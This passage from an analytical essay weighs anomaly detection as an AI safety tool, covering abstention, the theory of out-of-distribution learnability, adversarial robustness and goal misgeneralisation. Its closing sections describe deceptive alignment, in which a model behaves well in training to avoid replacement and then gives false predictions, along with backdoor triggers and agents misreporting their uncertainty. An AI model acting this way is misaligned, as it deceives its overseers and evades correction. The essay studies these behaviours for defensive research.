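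Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On an ordinary test, which treats a declined question as wrong, the model's accuracy falls from 89.5% to about 81%. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, the model still scores higher by answering everything, because the detector blocks more right answers than wrong ones. The realistic detector becomes worthwhile once a wrong answer does about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers probably do that much harm in medical advice, but they may not in trivia.

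Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a similar problem with truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because greater accuracy is greater capability. Abstention can be separated from accuracy in the same way. The detector in the example adds nothing to what the model has learned, and the model gives fewer correct answers with it. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition of general capabilities, the detector has not made the model more capable.

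A customer might still think that detecting errors makes a model more capable, especially if the model is an agent that carries out long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. It will finish about 67% of its tasks. If it recognises half of the steps it would have got wrong and asks a person to do them, the success rate rises to about 82%. The agent is no more intelligent, but it is more useful, and a company may be willing to give it work that it couldn't do before.

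In that example, a person supplies the missing ability, so the time people can spare limits the gain. If the agent could pass unfamiliar steps to a stronger and more expensive AI model, the two models together would complete more tasks without human help. This would count as a capability gain in a test of the whole system, even though the only new part was a detector.

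## Whether detection can be made robust, and whether that is a separate problem

The abstention examples assumed a detector that catches most of the inputs it should. The third premise is that researchers can build detectors that keep doing this outside their own test sets, both on unanticipated kinds of anomaly and on inputs that an adversary has chosen. Detectors succeed on unanticipated anomalies in some conditions and fail in others, and theory partly explains which. The results against adversaries are much worse, and detecting adversarial inputs is closely related to making classifiers robust.

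### What a classifier's features leave out

Li and colleagues think most detectors are weak on new kinds of anomaly because they measure the wrong thing. A classifier can be confident even when none of its labels applies, as in the example of the aeroplane classified as a cat. Detectors that use embeddings have a similar weakness, because an input from outside the training distribution can still have an embedding similar to those of normal inputs.

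In their simplest demonstration, the team trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test images correctly. They then used photographs of dogs as anomalies and scored them by their Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class centre. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. The network had presumably learned to tell cats from trucks by features such as fur and faces, which dogs also have.

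Three classes is an artificially small number, so Li and colleagues also looked for the same failure in four ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that used labelled examples of normal and anomalous embeddings to learn to separate the two. A real detector doesn't have such examples, so the team treats the oracle's AUROC as the best any detector using those embeddings could achieve, and the shortfall from 100% as irreducible error. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate normal embeddings from difficult anomalies.

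"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the embeddings. The Mahalanobis score draws a curved one, and a detector could also use earlier layers of the network. But the oracle had the large advantage of seeing the anomalies beforehand, so its errors are still good evidence that some of the information is missing or hard to extract.

Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, mainly because they had no way to select the right features. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the directions that worked best for a particular set of anomalies raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set were poor for others. Those chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of unfamiliar object categories, made the detector worse at spotting textures and wild species. This is a serious problem for unanticipated anomalies, since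 choosing the right features requires knowing what the anomalies look like.

Detectors based on a classifier's probabilities confused normal images with anomalies. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a good classifier should spread its probability among them. Probability-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, the classifier's confidence was as high on pictures of striped textures as on normal images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the common scores missed more than 60% of anomalies on average across 14 models.

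The team found similar failures in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When they gave it examples from two other datasets, its uncertainty scores missed more than 92% of the examples from one and more than 95% from the other. The second figure may be less of a concern, because that dataset poses the same kind of question with the same possible answers, and an operator may not want the model to flag inputs it answers correctly.

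### Why the usual remedies fall short

Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of anomalies, helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most of the new classes that Li and colleagues tested. It did not help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used in training. It also lowered the network's accuracy on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions by more than 10%. For example, a network that has learned to be unsure about strange pictures may also become unsure about a cat at night.

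Another remedy is to give the classifier an extra label for "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, because they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. So the extra label works if developers can collect examples that represent future anomalies, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic in areas such as driving, where each surprise is different.

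Some researchers train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of an anomaly. The networks disagree because limited data leaves several solutions plausible, so more normal data tends to make them agree, even about anomalies. In a small experiment with a related method, detection got worse as normal data increased.

Scale helps more than any of these, which agrees with the evidence on pretraining. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes for classifiers used as detectors. But scaling brought slow progress on ImageNet-OOD. The largest model they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of web images, still had more than 5% irreducible error by the oracle test. The best of six detectors remained well below the oracle at every model size. A larger model learns more features, but the detector still has no reliable way to identify which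 of them matter.

### Why a model of normal data is not enough

A generative model seems better suited to anomaly detection than a classifier, because it learns what the training data look like instead of how to sort them. It can estimate p(x), the probability density of an input x under the training distribution, and a detector can flag inputs with a low p(x).

Li and colleagues object that a low p(x) is different from a high probability of being an anomaly. By Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence that x is an anomaly depends on the ratio

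p(x | anomaly) / p(x | normal)

A generative model trained on normal data supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is an input's probability density among anomalies divided by its density among normal inputs. In one example, inputs are single numbers. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A terrible model that places the centre of the normal data at −1,000 flags the largest numbers and achieves an AUROC of 92.1%, the highest possible.

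The terrible model scores higher only because these anomalies happen to be on the high side. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the perfect model would still score 85.5%. The example therefore proves that a better model of normal data can be worse at detecting particular anomalies, but not that modelling normal data is a bad choice when we don't know where the anomalies will be.

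The experiments are harder to dismiss. The team modelled the embeddings of ImageNet photographs with a set of bell curves, and detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse. Generative models that fitted celebrity faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as anomalies. A diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, failed badly as a detector. Earlier researchers had found generative models that gave anomalies a higher probability than normal images.

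An anomalous input can be more probable than any normal one. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, since each flip is more likely to be heads than tails. Anyone who saw that sequence would suspect something was wrong, because normal sequences have about 600 heads. But a detector that looked only for low probability would rate it as the most normal sequence. Researchers can test for typical sequences instead, but there are many ways to define "typical", and different definitions flag different inputs.

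Li and colleagues do not claim that detection is impossible, since a dog is obviously different from a truck. They want methods that directly estimate the probability that an input came from outside the training distribution, but they don't offer one. Any such method would need some assumption about what inputs from outside that distribution look like.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study which assumptions are enough to make anomaly detection learnable. They consider families of detection problems, where each problem has one source of normal inputs and one source of anomalies. An algorithm sees only normal examples and picks a detector from a permitted set. Detection is learnable for a family if a single algorithm gets as close as desired to the best permitted detector, on every problem in the family, as the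 number of examples grows.

If the family contains every possible problem, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial set of detectors. The difficulty is overlap, meaning that the same input could be normal or anomalous. A detector makes fewer mistakes by accepting such inputs if anomalies are rare, and by flagging them if anomalies are common. The normal training examples contain no information about how common anomalies will be, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both cases.

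Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable across all problems without overlap if three conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one permitted detector would flag it.
- The permitted detectors have limited complexity (in technical terms, a finite VC dimension).
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a permitted detector can accept.

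Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet the first two conditions, and they meet the third if there are infinitely many possible inputs. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough network makes detection learnable. This result technically covers digital images, but it helps little in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. The theorem guarantees that detection will eventually succeed, but not that it will do so with a realistic amount of data.

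Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC. Measuring detectors with the AUROC therefore does not avoid the problem, although that metric doesn't depend on how common anomalies are.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They use a weaker requirement for learnability, which lets the number of examples needed vary from problem to problem. Even then, a lack of overlap between normal and anomalous data is not enough, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many problems, including some where anomalies are right next to the normal examples. This result also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection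 would be learnable.

Detection becomes learnable if every anomaly is more than some known distance τ from every possible normal input. The algorithm draws a ball of radius τ around each normal training example, accepts new inputs that fall inside a ball and flags the rest. No anomaly can be inside a ball, so the algorithm never misses one. With more training examples, the balls cover more of the normal inputs, and false alarms become rarer.

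The weakness is the number of examples required. Suppose inputs have 20 features that range from 0 to 1, and each ball reaches 0.1 in every direction. Covering the whole range takes five balls along each feature, or 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) in total. Real data fill much less of the space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because of convenient properties like this. They also prove that a gap is unnecessary if the probability density changes smoothly enough and the algorithm knows how smoothly. In their view, detection "may not be as impossible in theory as previously thought".

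The theory fits the experiments fairly well. The gap assumption is plausible for handwritten digits because they are far from photographs of animals. Dogs are close to cats in the embeddings of a network trained only to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, but a network that had also learned to tell dogs from cats might have created the gap. For unanticipated anomalies, the premise is reasonable if the model's features separate them clearly from normal inputs, but the operator may be unable to check this in advance.

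### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

An adversary can try to remove whatever gap exists. Researchers usually study this with changes to images that are small by some measure of distance. Tramèr (2022) proves, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, that noticing such a change and refusing to answer is not much easier than labeling the changed image correctly.

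The proof concerns a detector, which is a classifier that either accepts an image and labels it or rejects the image. The detector is robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr uses the detector to build a classifier that always gives a label. If the detector accepts an image, the new classifier copies the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

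The new classifier is robust at distance ε/2, for the following reasons.

1. Suppose an adversary changes x by at most ε/2, producing the image x̂.
2. The search around x̂ always finds something, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
3. The search may find a different image, x′. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
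4. The detector gives the correct label to every image it accepts within ε of x, so its label for x′ is correct.

If the detector accepts x̂ immediately, no search is needed, and the label is correct because x̂ is also within ε of x. The argument applies to each image separately, so a detector that is robust on 75% of images at distance ε gives a classifier that is robust on at least 75% at distance ε/2. Error-correcting codes use the same principle, since a code that can detect errors of a certain size can correct errors half that size.

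Nobody could use this classifier, because the search takes too long. Suppose each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255 (ε = 8/255). The search then covers changes of up to 4 in either direction, so each of the 3,072 values has up to nine possibilities. The number of candidate images can have more than 2,900 digits. Cleverer methods can skip most of them, but no known method for neural networks is both fast and guaranteed to find an accepted image whenever one exists.

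The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector that rejects any image within ε/2 of one the classifier labels differently. Suppose the adversary moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result. Some image halfway between is within ε/2 of both. It must have the same label as the manipulated image, or the detector would have rejected that image, and the same label as x, because the classifier is robust at x. The accepted label is therefore correct. This detector is also slow, and it rejects some ordinary images on which the classifier is not robust.

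### Twelve implausible results

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. From each detector's reported results, he calculated how accurate the implied slow classifier would be, then compared that with the accuracy of the best robust classifier known at the time. In 12 cases, the implied classifier was far more accurate.

Two of the 12 came from researchers mentioned earlier. The 2018 paper that introduced the Mahalanobis score also tested it on adversarial images. Its results implied that a classifier could reach at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 10/255, when the best known classifier reached 59%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's separate paper on detecting adversarial images implied at least 76% accuracy on ImageNet under changes of 5/255, compared with 30% for the best known classifier. Neither paper presented its results as a breakthrough in classification.

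A slow classifier might be easier to build than a fast one, which would make the implied results less surprising. Tramèr can't rule this out, but he gives a reason to doubt it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on manipulated versions of its training images but does much worse on new ones, which suggests that what's lacking is data rather than computing power. The theorem's construction uses no additional data. It only takes more time on each answer, and nobody knows how to make a classifier much more robust that way.

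The more likely explanation is that the tests were too easy, since most used fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account. Detectors have often failed once researchers tested them against attackers who knew about the detector.

Results with mathematical guarantees, which a weak test can't inflate, match the theorem closely. One certified detector was robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images to changes of up to 8/255, and one certified classifier was robust on 39% to changes half that size. When both sizes were doubled, the figures were 32% for the detector and 33% for the classifier. Being able to reject inputs seems to let a system withstand changes about twice as large, which is useful but far from a solution.

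### Anomalies in disguise

Tramèr's theorem is about manipulated versions of normal images, but an adversary can also start with a real anomaly and alter it until the detector accepts it. To withstand this, a detector has to classify inputs correctly as normal or anomalous even after small changes. This is also robust classification, with the added difficulty that the training data may contain only one of the two classes.

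Making the original classifier robust is not enough to make anomaly detection robust. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) shows this with a toy problem whose inputs are points on a plane, with two normal classes and two regions of anomalies. Training on manipulated normal points protected those points, but manipulated anomalies could still go undetected. Training on manipulated anomalies had the opposite result. Only a network trained on both resisted both kinds of manipulation.

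Their method, HALO, applies this to images by combining outlier exposure with training that keeps the network's output stable under small changes to both normal images and anomalies. The table gives average AUROCs over six sets of anomalies for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255.

| Training method | No manipulation (%) | Manipulated anomalies (%) | Both kinds manipulated (%) |
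|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust classifier training (TRADES) | 72.0 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

An AUROC near zero is much worse than chance. It means the detector rated nearly every manipulated anomaly as more normal than the normal images. Outlier exposure was the best method in the table without an adversary but was useless against one, which confirms that success on new kinds of anomaly is no evidence of success against an attack. TRADES, which trains only the classifier to be robust, also gave the detector some protection, so the two problems overlap more on real images than in the toy example. HALO was clearly better than TRADES, though it scored about five points lower than outlier exposure on ordinary detection. On the hardest anomalies, from CIFAR-100, HALO's AUROC was 67.5% when the adversary manipulated only the anomalies and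 48.9% when it manipulated the normal images too.

HALO requires retraining the network, and avoiding retraining is the main convenience of a post-hoc detector. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes ROSS, a post-hoc alternative. ROSS makes 25 copies of an input, adds random noise to each, scores them and takes the median score. It also measures how much the scores vary, since anomalies tend to have less stable scores than normal images. It counts stability as further evidence that an input is normal only if the median score already looks normal. The next table gives average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for manipulated anomalies. The fDBD score measures how close an input is to the boundaries between classes.

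| Detector | Changes up to 2/255 (%) | Up to 4/255 (%) | Up to 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Energy score | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| fDBD | 69.5 | 43.5 | 17.9 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0 | 74.6 | 58.8 |

ROSS greatly improves on the scores it starts from, but at 8/255 it is only a little better than chance. When CIFAR-100 was the normal data, the best version scored 44.7%, which is worse than chance. These figures may also be too favourable, because the attacks in the main tests targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues describe their method as a first line of defence and acknowledge that stronger attacks may require a retrained network.

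Some researchers look for guarantees instead of better test scores, but a guarantee can omit what matters most, the share of anomalies caught. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector that keeps learning after deployment and has a certified limit on contamination and false alarms. In a stress test, an adversary made the anomalies increasingly similar to normal data. The average false-alarm rate stayed below 6%, as guaranteed, but the share of anomalies caught fell from 61.5% to 21.6% under the mildest disguise and to 0.4% under the strongest. Flagging inputs at random with the same false-alarm rate would have caught about ten times as many of the most disguised anomalies.

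*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) gives a guarantee for detecting adversarial images when the manipulation exceeds a minimum size, based on how far an input's embedding lies from its nearest neighbour in the training data. A developer could combine such a detector with a classifier that is robust to smaller changes, but Tramèr's theorem would still apply to the combination. If the combination were robust up to some distance, a classifier robust up to half that distance would also exist.

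### Whether scale will solve it

A large advance in either robust detection or robust classification is therefore a similar advance in the other, if computing time is ignored, so working on detection does not avoid the difficulty of classification. This weakens the case for treating the detection of manipulated inputs as a separate research area, though research on either problem may still produce methods that help with both.

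The same connection supports the argument's first premise, that ordinary progress will not produce good detectors. If robust classification does not come with scale, robust detection probably won't either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on manipulated CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary classifiers label nearly all CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the team's best robust network reached 74% under pixel changes of up to 8/255, a record. They predict that accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

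Part of the remaining gap comes from a flaw in the test. Some manipulated images no longer looked like their original labels, so people also scored only about 90%. Better training methods could also make the computing estimate obsolete. But these networks had all been trained to resist attacks, so the results, if anything, overstate how much ordinary scaling would help. Among the vision models in *Safetywashing*, resistance to gradient-based attacks was negatively correlated with accuracy.

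Some evidence points the other way. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in the size of an image model lowered attack success rates by about 13 percentage points. Most of those attacks added random noise, masked parts of the image, or changed its style or quality, without searching for the most damaging change. The result is therefore stronger evidence that larger models handle unfamiliar conditions than that they resist a determined adversary.

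For language models, the question is still open. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews earlier studies, some of which found larger models harder to attack, and concludes that they don't settle whether scale helps or hurts overall. Tramèr's theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it requires a measure of distance under which a small change leaves the correct answer the same, and in text adding a single "not" can reverse the correct answer.

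The first and third premises are therefore in tension when there is an adversary. The evidence that scale won't produce robust detectors is strongest for small changes to images, but researchers who worked directly on that problem have also made slow progress. Detectors for unanticipated anomalies work better, but much of their improvement has come from ordinary pretraining.

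## Whether flagging unfamiliar inputs catches dangerous behaviour

Even a detector that no adversary could fool would only measure how unfamiliar an input is. The argument's fourth premise is that the inputs the detector flags include the dangerous ones. But it might miss a request for a convincing phishing email, which is harmful but fairly ordinary by now. It might also flag a harmless request for a limerick in Old Norse because such requests are unusual.

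### Unusual or dangerous

There is good reason to expect harm in unfamiliar situations. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, points out that developers presumably wouldn't release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly after release, something about its situation has probably changed. In one of Plaut's examples, a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it couldn't identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Supporters of anomaly detection have this kind of harmful novelty in mind, but a detector can also flag harmless novelty, like the limerick, which only wastes a reviewer's time.

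Harm can also come from familiar inputs. Plaut acknowledges that some problems already exist in training, but developers miss them because they are rare or decide to accept them. If a medical chatbot learned a wrong dose from its training data, it may give that dose to everyone who asks, and neither the question nor the answer will look strange.

In a fourth case, harm builds up over many ordinary-looking steps. *Embodied Science* (2026), a paper about AI systems that run laboratory experiments, warns that individually permissible actions can become unsafe in combination. For example, heating a flask by two degrees is routine, but doing it fifty times in a row may not be. The paper proposes guard models that judge each plan against the history of the experiment. An anomaly detector could also score whole sequences instead of single steps, but long sequences rarely repeat, so almost every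 one is new in some way. Plaut mentions a related problem, where several AI agents cause harm together even though each behaves safely on its own.

### How many alarms would matter

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are anomalous. A detector catches 95% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary requests. It raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about one flag in 1,050 is a real anomaly. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, checking them all takes more than 3,300 hours. For half of the flags to be real anomalies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

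A true alarm in this sense means only that the request is unusual. Suppose 50 of the 10 million requests are harmful and 40 of those look familiar.

| Kind of request | Number | Flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar and harmful | 10 | 9.5 |
| Unfamiliar and harmless | 90 | 85.5 |
| Familiar and harmful | 40 | 0.4 |
| Familiar and harmless | 9,999,860 | 99,998.6 |

The detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs but only about ten of the 50 harmful requests. It flags familiar harmful requests no more often than it flags ordinary traffic, and a better anomaly score would not change that.

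An operator could send the flagged requests to a slower check, such as a large model that classifies each one as harmful or harmless. If the check filters out 99% of the harmless requests and keeps 90% of the harmful ones, reviewers are left with about 1,000 harmless requests and nine harmful ones, which is a manageable number. But this second check is what separates dangerous requests from unusual ones, and that requires some information about what makes a request dangerous. The detector cuts the traffic to the slower check by 99%. If the check were fast enough to run on every request, it could also catch most of the familiar harmful ones, and the detector would add little.

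### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in an unfamiliar setting. It may lose its skills, for example because the contrast of its images has changed, or it may keep them but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation is more worrying because a competent agent can do more damage and its behaviour may not look like a malfunction.

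One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. Going for the coin and going for the wall earned the same reward in training, so the agent had no way to learn which one its designers wanted.

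*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit marked locations in the correct order. During training, a partner often showed it the way, and the agent learned to follow the partner. It later followed a partner that visited the locations in the worst possible order. An anomaly detector might catch this failure, because the agent could observe its own rewards and a long run of penalties would probably have been rare by the end of training.

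CoinRun is a harder test, because only the coin, a small yellow object, has moved. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied whether anomaly scores could prompt the agent to ask for help at the right time. They trained one agent on the normal levels and an "expert" agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of the random levels, and the expert chose the next move whenever the anomaly score crossed a threshold. They varied the threshold to compare methods that asked for help equally often.

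Five of the scores measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and all five helped it reach the coin more often than it did alone. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin on the way. Two other scores used Deep SVDD, a detection method that learns a compact region around normal examples. One took the game's image as input, and the other took the agent's internal representation of that image.

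None of the seven methods did better than asking for help at random moments, and the five uncertainty scores did clearly worse. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because many came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues trained two more detectors on the test levels, which a real developer couldn't do, to find out how much better a method could perform. The detector that received the image triggered requests for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The detector that received only the agent's internal representation triggered them 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it. This second detector had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where the coin often was. The team concludes that the agent's internal representation probably didn't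 include the coin. If so, no detector that relies on that representation could detect that the coin had moved.

Plaut's agenda reports a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The more sophisticated detectors, including Deep SVDD and an ensemble method, did not beat a baseline that asked for help at random at the start of each level. The two best methods were the maximum softmax probability and a heuristic that asks for help with the same small probability at every step.

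The heuristic performed best even though it uses no information from the game. It works because an agent that hasn't found the coin keeps playing, so it gets more chances to ask for help. With a 1% chance per step, it would ask in about 39% of levels that last 50 steps and over 99% of those that last 500. In effect, it asks when a task is taking too long. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, a method that waits for it to get stuck would be much less useful.

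These results count against the premise, but they come from one video game and agents that are tiny by current standards. A larger model might have a richer representation that includes the coin. The detector would still have to give more weight to the coin's position than to the background colour, which also varies from level to level.

### Asking for help with a guarantee

The theory is more encouraging than the experiments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent can avoid catastrophe, defined as irreparable harm, almost as well as a human mentor while asking for help less and less often.

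Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try everything and learn from their mistakes, which is unacceptable if one mistake can be fatal. In this model, the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and the goal is to maximise the product of those chances. This is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

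Without further assumptions, an agent that rarely asks for help cannot reliably avoid catastrophe. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 1,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average 0.025% risk of catastrophe. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help an agent predict it in another. An agent that takes a million steps but asks for help only 100 times will learn the safe action in at most 100 sections. It will have to guess in about 900,000 steps and will be wrong in roughly half of them, which makes catastrophe practically certain. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that some problem like this defeats every agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero.

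The agent can succeed with two assumptions. One is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn by ordinary methods when mistakes are harmless. The other, which they call local generalisation, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The algorithm then works as follows:

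1. A standard learning method proposes an action. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor.
2. The agent occasionally asks the mentor at random, to keep these weights up to date.
3. Otherwise, the agent searches its record of earlier requests for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If even that situation is too far away, the agent asks for help. If not, it takes the proposed action.

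The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check, an anomaly detector, limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The proof is the best theoretical support for the premise because it depends on anomaly detection.

The guarantee is weak at realistic scales, though. If each situation is described by n numbers, the limit on requests for help over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for an agent that takes a million steps is 100,000 requests when n is 1, but about 720,000 when n is 10, and describing an image takes thousands of numbers. The agent will eventually become self-sufficient, but under the theorem it could still ask for help at almost every step for a very long time.

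Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only a few pixels, so the new level is very similar to an old one by pixel distance, but the right action is different. The second assumption, local generalisation, is therefore reasonable only if the distance measure reflects what matters for safety. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm's need for perfect distances is unrealistic and does not intend it for practical use.

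*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which an action can permanently change what the agent can do later. The agent stays safe and earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Plaut's agenda also describes an algorithm for agents without a mentor, which fall back on a safe default in very unfamiliar situations. The algorithm assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar, which means assuming that there are no sudden disasters.

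Asking about danger directly may work better than measuring unfamiliarity, at least for language models. In another experiment from the agenda, researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved simulated tools and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The researchers didn't use an anomaly score. They also didn't test a prompt that only asked the models to be careful, so the gain may not have come from the option to quit.

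However, good judgment about when to ask doesn't seem to come automatically with skill. *Hil-bench (human-in-loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and Luo, 2026) reports that leading coding agents solve complex tasks when they have all the details but fail when the instructions are incomplete or ambiguous. Vague instructions are so common that an anomaly detector would probably not help much here either.

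All of these methods rely on the agent's cooperation. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, and presents the approach as part of training an agent to be safe, not as a way to catch an unsafe one.

### Flagging unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch a model that gives acceptable-looking answers for the wrong reasons. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

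Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch it, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will be safe, but a prediction that it will appear on camera isn't enough. A robber could leave a fake diamond or tamper with the cameras. The method has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
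2. Explain, in terms of the model's internal calculations, why it predicts a diamond in these cases. The explanation might be that the model represents a stable object which reflects light into every camera.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
4. If it doesn't, flag the case.

In the mathematical version, f(x) is a number that measures some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond, and E[f] is the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the method checks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the factors that normally make f vary. If they account for only a small part of it, the model has probably reached its output in a new way.

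This could solve some of the problems with ordinary anomaly detection. It would raise fewer alarms for harmless novelty, because an unusual input wouldn't trigger one if the model handled it in the usual way. It could also catch some of the harm on familiar inputs by flagging those the model handled strangely. It still wouldn't catch the chatbot with the wrong dose, because the model would give that answer for its normal reason.

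Christiano also hopes to catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. In his example, a model that predicts videos wants to maximise the number of paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it expects to be replaced otherwise. After release, it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but its answers vary with its beliefs about the video during training and with its strategy after release. A good enough method might detect this difference.

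Christiano suggests backdoors as a first test. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. The defender commits to a detection method, an attacker then plants a backdoor, and the defender has to recognise inputs that activate it. Christiano expects this to be far easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger, because the defender only has to judge whether a given input activates the backdoor.

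### What counts as a normal reason

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of an explanation for this purpose, as Christiano said at the outset. Even if there were one, someone would still have to decide how broad the "normal reason" should be.

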